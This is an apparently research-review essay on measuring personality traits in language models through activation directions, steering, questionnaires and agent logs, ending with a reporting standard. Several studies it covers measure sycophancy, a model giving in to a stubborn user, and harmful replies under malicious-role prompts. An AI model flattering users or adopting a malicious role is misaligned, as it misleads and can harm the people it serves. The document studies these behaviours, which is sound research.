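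Two models can have the same similarity matrix and still behave differently, because the matrix records how concepts relate to one another but not where a model's activations usually lie along each direction. For example, if two models have identical directions for deference and warmth, their matrices are the same. But if one scores 2 on deference during an argument and the other scores −1, the first is much more likely to give in. Later layers can also respond differently to the same score. In the study of occupational roles, for example, Llama's vectors passed nearly the same tests as Qwen's but had much less effect on Llama's behaviour.

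There is also no strong reason to expect the arrangement of emotions to predict which model gives in to a stubborn user. Jeong concludes that the difference must arise in processing that uses the shared representation, but ten questions and one pair of models are too few to show where. A more direct test would build a deference direction in each model and record the model's scores along it during the arguments.

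### When trait directions form

Vectors from different stages of one model's training are easier to compare, because each stage continues from the last and largely keeps the meaning of each vector entry. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 17 saved versions of the base model OLMo-3-7B to trace four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) through pretraining. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character instead ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and had the model continue the text.

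Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract vectors that steered the model after just 0.22% of pretraining. The traits developed at different speeds. Steering towards evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely appeared by the end. The early vectors also steered the finished instruct model. They conclude that pretraining creates the directions and later training mostly adjusts how strongly the model expresses them. Evil and sycophancy fell most during direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Impoliteness had already dropped in an earlier stage, when the model learned from example answers.

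The claim that the same direction persists throughout is too strong. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. This is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but only about 9% of each vector's squared length lies along the other. The shared part could be specific to evil or reflect a more general nastiness, especially since the vectors for evil and impolite changed in parallel. Steering with the early vector for one trait and scoring the other trait would help distinguish these possibilities.

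The results for Apertus-8B were broadly similar, but they can't confirm the earlier date because the first available version had already completed 1.4% of pretraining. Evil was an exception. Its vectors from before the 13-trillion-token mark, which came late in pretraining, had almost no effect on the instruct version, so an early direction doesn't always remain usable.

### Which traits models show by default

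Later training also determines which traits a finished model shows without prompting. Zeng and colleagues audited 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait a default if the model's ordinary answers averaged at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering added no more than 10 points. A trait was steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. The rest resisted steering or extraction. The table lists evil, which gpt-oss refused to portray, as resistant.

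| Group of traits | Qwen3-8B: default / steerable / resistant | gpt-oss-20b: default / steerable / resistant |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents (9) | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |
| Primary school teaching (8) | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Clinicians (17) | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General, including the Big Five (19) | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |

Qwen and gpt-oss were very similar in professional behaviour, and their clinician defaults matched the psychologist's judgement of what is desirable on 16 of 17 traits. They differed most on the general traits, which matter most for personality research. Steering brought out most of these traits in Qwen but fewer than half in gpt-oss. gpt-oss already showed more of them by default, and steering failed to bring out several others.

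Part of this difference may come from the measurement. gpt-oss-20b judged the answers, including its own. Zeng and colleagues also applied the same multiples of each vector to both models, although the same multiple can steer one model much more strongly than the other. They ran no random-vector controls. The default labels depend less on steering, but they describe how a judge reads the model's answers, so a default of "ethical" or "resourceful" isn't evidence of how the model behaves in real tasks.

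### How far the tested models are from the strongest ones

Most of the models in these comparisons have between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and many date from 2024. The strongest models of late 2026 are closed systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their developers don't publish parameter counts, so the exact difference in size is unknown, but these models are far more capable and can work alone on software for hours. An 8-billion-parameter model that answers questionnaires is a poor proxy for them.

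Refusal directions transferred well in open models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, which gives some grounds for optimism about larger models. But Gilg and colleagues' preference probe failed to transfer to a trained persona in Qwen 3.5 122B, so size alone doesn't make measurements transferable. There is little evidence on personality at any model size. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their map of 385 character traits comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, so it can't show whether different systems converge on the same structure.

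Hollowell's study is the most direct comparison between an open model and a closed commercial one. It took the emotion analysis done on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated it on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 new stories that Claude wrote from the original prompts. The leading dimension accounted for 26.7% of the variance in Gemma and about 27% in Claude. Its correlation with human ratings of pleasantness was 0.72 in Gemma and 0.81 in Claude. The correlation with ratings of arousal, or emotional intensity, was almost the same in both models (0.67 and 0.66). But in Gemma the arousal correlation appeared only in late layers and only when all 171 emotions were included, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

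Some of this agreement could arise just because the two models learned from similar text. Gemma's fixed token embeddings, which involve no processing of the stories, already correlated with pleasantness at 0.48. Hollowell also left out steering, so the study can't show whether the emotion vectors affect Gemma's behaviour as they do Claude's.

Closing the gap requires access to a closed model's activations. The developer's own researchers have this access, which is how Sofroniew and colleagues could study Claude. Outside researchers need the developer to grant it, because ordinary paid access returns text and not the residual stream. In the meantime, they can test large open models, as Armstrong and colleagues did by storing the weights of their two largest models at 4 bits.

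Developers could also help without giving outsiders access to their models. They could run a public set of contrast pairs through their strongest model and publish the resulting similarity matrix, along with how well results from two halves of the examples agreed. Outsiders could then compare the matrix with those from open models the same day. For 21 traits, the matrix contains 210 distinct numbers and reveals neither the model's weights nor the trait vectors.

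## Deciding what a trait score may be said to mean

Suppose a direction for conscientiousness gives repeatable scores, differs from the direction for agreeableness, and tracks careful work on several tasks. The researcher still has to decide what to call her result. "Conscientiousness" names a pattern that psychologists found in people, and researchers disagree about whether the word means anything comparable in a language model.

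### Do human constructs apply to models?

Some researchers hold that human constructs apply to language models because the constructs describe how a system functions. We call people conscientious because their checking, planning and promise-keeping go together and predict how well they work, whatever their brains are made of. These researchers therefore consider a system that shows the same pattern of behaviour conscientious in the sense that matters. Sofroniew and colleagues rely on a similar argument when they describe "functional emotions" in Claude. Serapio-García and colleagues report that their Big Five inventory adequately captured the variation in the strongest models' answers, although a factor analysis of those answers gave imperfect results. They also hope that others will develop tests specifically for models.

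The best recent evidence for this view concerns intentions to do specific things, which are narrower than traits. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models a questionnaire and then a task in the same conversation. One questionnaire measured the Big Five, and the other was based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, a psychological theory about such intentions, for example to turn over cards carefully in a particular game. In people, these intentions correlate about 0.47 with behaviour, while broad traits rarely exceed 0.20. In the models, answers to the second questionnaire correlated 0.67 with behaviour for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking. On the same tasks, the most predictive Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07.

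However, these correlations come from about 54 runs of each model with different sampling settings and system prompts, so they don't show which of two models is more honest. Models also tended to adopt a policy after evaluating it, so some of the agreement comes from earlier text influencing later text. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation remained for honesty but fell sharply for sycophancy. Even within one conversation, the average correlation across tasks ranged from 0.75 in Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A relationship predicted by a theory of human psychology can therefore hold in one model and reverse in another, so researchers can't assume that it will hold in a new model.

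Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, argues more cautiously that human constructs carry over to models only as analogues that need fresh validation. Lin's dual-validity framework combines psychometrics, which concerns what a score means, with causal inference, which concerns what an experiment can show. Research on models needs both because the same output often serves as the indicator of a trait and the outcome of an experiment. If a researcher steers a model and rates its replies for conscientiousness, a poor rating scale invalidates the experiment. If steering also makes the replies longer, a scale that rewards length will seem to measure conscientiousness.

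The framework requires more evidence for stronger claims. A researcher who uses a model to score other people's emails mainly needs accuracy and robustness to rewording. To describe the model's own behaviour in psychological terms, she also needs evidence about how the indicators relate to each other and how the score relates to other measures. A claim that the model simulates people requires a match with human data that holds when the format changes. The most demanding claim, that the model explains human thinking, requires evidence about its internal processes as well as its answers.

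Lin also adopts a strict condition for validity from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues, which requires that the attribute exist in the system and that changes in it cause changes in the score. Since a model can't be assumed to have human self-discipline, Lin suggests that an analogue of conscientiousness might consist of systematically structured replies and formatting that stays consistent with the goal. This definition avoids assuming too much, but it loses most of what makes the trait useful. A model could meet it while presenting wrong figures in a neat table. An analogue that included checking, finishing and following through would be closer to the original theory and just as observable.

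Others think that human constructs are the wrong units altogether. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare a personality test for a model to a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero doesn't mean that the robot is dead. Their technical argument concerns measurement invariance, which requires that

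*F*(*X* | ξ = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | ξ = *y*)

where *F* is the distribution of answers *X*, ξ is the trait, *y* is a level of it and *g* is a group. In words, people and models with the same level of a trait should give the same distribution of answers. Suppose that one extra point of conscientiousness raises agreement with "I follow a schedule" by 0.8 points in people but by 0.1 in models. Identical answers from a person and a model would then imply very different things about the trait.

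Someone who thinks human constructs carry over to models and someone who wants validated analogues would run many of the same tests. They disagree mainly about what to assume before the results are in. Someone who thinks models need their own constructs makes a more distinctive prediction, that models won't differ from one another along the same dimensions as people do.

### Factors in questionnaire answers

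When people fill in a good Big Five inventory, each item is linked mainly to one of five factors. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Sühr, Samadi and colleagues looked for this pattern in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They gave each model a 60-item inventory 100 times per set-up, mostly with a different persona each time, and extracted five components from the answers. No model reproduced the human pattern in any set-up. These models are now very old, and most of the variation came from the personas. The result therefore shows that the models portrayed a population of people badly, but it is weak evidence about the dimensions on which models themselves differ.

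Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, studied those dimensions directly, using 50 models and 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, emotion and thinking style. They gave each model one item at a time and asked for a single number. They combined each model's answers to a questionnaire into one score, weighted towards the main way the models' answers varied. They then ran a principal component analysis on the resulting 50-by-45 table of scores. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance and the second 12.0%. If the 45 scores had been unrelated, the first would have explained about 8% by chance.

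Plisiecki and colleagues call this the "Pinocchio dimension". Models that score high on it more readily endorse statements about having inner experiences and less readily endorse socially desirable ones. Two findings support this description. On some items, models' answers differed less when the prompt asked for a typical human's answer, and a score based on those items correlated 0.86 with the component. Three psychology interns who didn't know the hypothesis rated the content of 289 items. Inner-life content and social desirability each helped predict how an item related to the component, but all six rated properties together explained only 22% of the differences between items.

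A general tendency to agree with statements, which Meyer and colleagues found to be strong in models, could also contribute. It would shift all the items in the same direction, so an analysis of why items differ would miss it. The 47.1% also applies to the summary scores rather than to individual answers. The study reduces a Big Five inventory to one number, so it can't find five factors there and doesn't show that models vary on only one main dimension. It does give a good reason not to interpret a difference between two models on a human questionnaire as a difference in the human trait. Models from one developer can also be far apart. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5 on the component and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.5.

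Designing constructs for models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The five factors in Contreras's questionnaire (responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity) replicated well and were distinct from the Big Five, but the scores were barely related to behaviour. Direct statements and short scenarios about the same kinds of behaviour also ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

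### Factors in what agents do

Another approach is to look for factors in recorded behaviour instead of questionnaire answers. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 published records of models working as agents on tasks such as programming, research and customer dialogue. They analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models and 50 harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions. Another model labelled what the agent did at each step, such as planning or evaluating, and a standard dictionary program counted words by type.

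This produced 318 features. Zhao and colleagues removed the average effects of task and harness, then kept the 79 features that passed three tests. A feature had to give similar averages in two halves of a model's runs on one task (reliability of at least 0.7), rank models somewhat similarly across tasks (average correlation of at least 0.3), and have at least 10% of its remaining variance between models. Separate factor analyses gave two factors for the action features and four for the language features.

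| Factor | What a high-scoring model does |
|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just observed before acting |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with remarks such as "Great" |
| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "never", "all" and "always" |

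The first two factors and the responsible and energetic factors each resemble a Big Five trait, but none correlated significantly with models' self-reported scores on that trait. For example, self-reported conscientiousness correlated only 0.12 with the planful factor. Newer models were more planful (0.42) and much less "responsible" (−0.68), and planfulness was the only factor associated with greater task success (0.38).

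These factors are more plausibly about behaviour than any questionnaire score, but some have names that are broader than what they measure. "Responsible" measures polite and cooperative wording, so a model could score high without checking any figures. "Planful" counts plans that appear in the record. Nearly all OpenAI models scored below average on it, but OpenAI usually hides its models' full reasoning, so some of them may make plans that the record doesn't show. Factors derived from behaviour need the same validation as any other measure.

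### From differences between models to one model

A factor found by comparing models' averages describes which features go together across models. It doesn't necessarily describe how one model varies from run to run. This invented example counts the plans a model states and the figures it checks in three runs.

| Model | Plans stated | Figures checked in the same runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
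| B | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |

The models' averages are 2, 5 and 8 on both measures, so the correlation between models is 1. A researcher might name the shared factor "diligence". Yet within each model the correlation is −1, perhaps because time spent planning leaves less time for checking. If a user made model A plan more, it would check less.

Runs of the same model also vary widely in Zhao and colleagues' data. Their 10% threshold allows up to 90% of a feature's remaining variance to lie between runs of the same model. A single run reveals very little about the model, but an average over the roughly 350 runs available per model can still be very reliable. If two runs correlate at only 0.1, the Spearman–Brown formula gives that average a reliability of 0.97.

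Factors found by comparing models are even weaker evidence about activations. Models that plan more might also check more because some developers reward both in training, even if each model controls the two behaviours through separate mechanisms. A researcher could test this by running one open model many times on the same tasks and measuring whether runs with more planning also have more checking. She could then compute an activation direction from the runs with more and less planning, and test whether steering along it also changes checking. Plisiecki and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues studied only what models wrote, so their factors are suggestions about what to look for inside a model.

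Sühr and colleagues asked in 2023 whether a language model is more like one person or a whole population. Answers from one model under 100 personas, repeated answers from one model without a persona, and average answers from each of 50 models are three different kinds of data. A factor found in one may be absent from the others. Fifty models also amount to fewer than 50 independent cases, because many share a developer, training data or a base model.

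### Who bears the trait

If a trait score describes a model's disposition at all, that disposition could belong to the network, to the assistant character the network usually produces, or to a temporary state within one conversation. A trait like conscientiousness seems least likely to belong to the network, since the same weights can produce both a meticulous accountant and a slacker. A claim about the network would need evidence that something stays the same across such characters.

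*The Assistant Axis* provides the most detailed evidence about the assistant character. It had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as analyst and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The main dimension of variation ran from fantastical or dramatic characters to roles like evaluator and consultant. The models' ordinary replies lay almost at the consultant end of this dimension, but nearer the middle of the other leading dimensions. So the assistant is a recognisable character with a definite place among the others.

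This character seems to have human origins. Adding the axis from an instruct model to the activations of its base model led the base model to describe its work more often as that of a therapist or consultant, and its traits more often as friendly or helpful. This somewhat supports the view that human constructs carry over to language models.

The same study, though, points to a confound in measuring conscientiousness. In a repeat of the analysis with 240 traits, the main dimension had "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" at one end and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" at the other. A higher conscientiousness score may therefore mean only that the model has moved closer to its usual assistant manner. Researchers should check how much of the score remains after removing the assistant axis from the trait direction.

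The assistant character is also less stable than a human personality. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to it during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away when a user discussed emotional problems or questioned the model about its own nature. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the next reply's position on the axis. To hold a model in place, the researchers used a method called activation capping, which replaces the activation *h* with

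*h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

where *v* is the assistant axis and τ is the lowest score allowed. If τ is 5 and the score is 2, the formula adds 3*v* and brings the score up to 5. If the score is already 6, nothing changes. Applied to several neighbouring layers in Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful replies to prompts that assign a malicious role by nearly 60%, without lowering performance on tests of ability. Training evidently places a model near the assistant character but doesn't keep it there.

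Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that identity is a state that situations bring out, and not a fixed attribute. They write a person's behaviour as

*Y* = *f*(τ, *I*, *X*) + ε

where τ now stands for the person's stable attributes, *I* is the identity active at the moment (such as parent or employee), *X* is the situation and ε is noise. They cite a study of Reddit users in which 72 to 74% of the variance in trait-related behaviour lay within persons, although this figure includes measurement noise. Harry and Feng prove, under two assumptions, that a simulation in which each person has one unchanging profile can't reproduce the responses to situations that are specific to that person. Their own alternative, which selects an identity for each situation, came closer to real variation within people on all five traits tested. It still didn't reproduce person-specific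 responses to a measurable degree.

Their argument concerns simulated people, but the same three parts are useful for describing a model. The network supplies what stays the same, the active character is the identity, and the task is the situation. Suppose model A scores 8 on careful work as an assistant and 4 as a salesperson, while model B scores 6 in both roles. Both average 6, so a single trait score would hide that A is the better choice as an assistant and B as a salesperson. A score is therefore useful only if it is reported with the character and the kind of task. In most studies, the data could support a claim only about the default assistant, in one version of the model, on tasks like those tested.

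### A standard for reporting

Research on language models now often borrows from psychology. *The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that 1,006 of 3,962 papers on language models at leading conferences and in one journal cited psychological research. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) sets out what to check and report at each stage of a study that applies psychological constructs to models. The table below follows the same principle, matching evidence to each of the four claims about trait directions.

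| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| The trait is decodable | Accuracy on new texts from a different source; a comparison with word counts and with random labels; a layer chosen on separate data |
| Traits are organised as in people | Enough traits for a meaningful shuffling test; the reliability of both tables; the Mantel correlation and slope, also after controlling for wording and for good versus bad |
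| The direction changes behaviour | Effects on something other than a questionnaire; random and unrelated trait directions as controls; side effects; removal of the direction if the claim is that the model normally uses it |
| The model has the trait | Stable scores across varied tasks without a persona; prediction of independently measured behaviour on other tasks; the expected relations to other traits; a named bearer |

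Every paper should also report the model version and date, the exact prompts, the layer and tokens, the zero point of the scale, and how many independent models or runs the statistics are based on. A paper that compares scores between models, or between models and people, also needs evidence of measurement invariance.

The claims in the table don't build on one another. A model could be reliably careful even if no single direction controlled its carefulness, so a failed steering experiment wouldn't refute the claim that it has the trait. Successful decoding, a match with human trait structure and successful steering wouldn't together establish that claim either, because a model that understands conscientiousness but works carelessly could show all three.

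Here is an invented abstract:

> We computed a conscientiousness direction in an 8-billion-parameter instruct model. It separated 100 new contrast pairs with 96% accuracy. Similarities among the model's Big Five directions correlated 0.71 with the correlations among those traits in humans. Steering along the direction raised the model's questionnaire score for conscientiousness from 3.9 to 4.6 out of 5. Without steering or a persona, 91% of 500 replies to everyday requests scored above the midpoint. We conclude that the model is conscientious.

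The 96% accuracy is good evidence that the model's activations distinguish this kind of text. But if the same language model wrote the old and new pairs, the direction may depend on that model's typical phrasing. The abstract also doesn't report whether a classifier based on word counts would do as well.

The comparison with people is much weaker. Five traits give only ten pairs, and a model that merely separated neuroticism from the other four, more desirable traits would usually get the signs right. Shuffling the labels of those four wouldn't change such a model's table, so 24 of the 120 possible orderings would fit the human data equally well, and a shuffling test could give a p-value no lower than 0.20. The abstract reports no such test, so a reader can't tell whether the match reflects more than a split between desirable and undesirable traits.

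The steering result concerns questionnaire answers and has no control. A direction that made the model agree with any flattering statement could have produced the same rise of 0.7 points.

Only the last result comes from the model's ordinary replies, and caricatured low examples could have set the midpoint so low that nearly any competent reply passed it. The researchers also didn't check whether high-scoring replies contained fewer mistakes, or whether the score predicted careful work on other tasks. A conclusion that fits the data would read:

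In one 8-billion-parameter model, a direction in the activations separates sentences written to show high conscientiousness from those written to show low conscientiousness. Adding this direction raises the model's conscientiousness score on a questionnaire, but we did not test whether other directions do the same. The pattern among the Big Five directions resembles the human pattern, possibly only because both separate desirable traits from undesirable ones. The model's ordinary replies score closer to our high examples than to our low ones. We did not measure how carefully the model works, so we cannot say whether it is conscientious.
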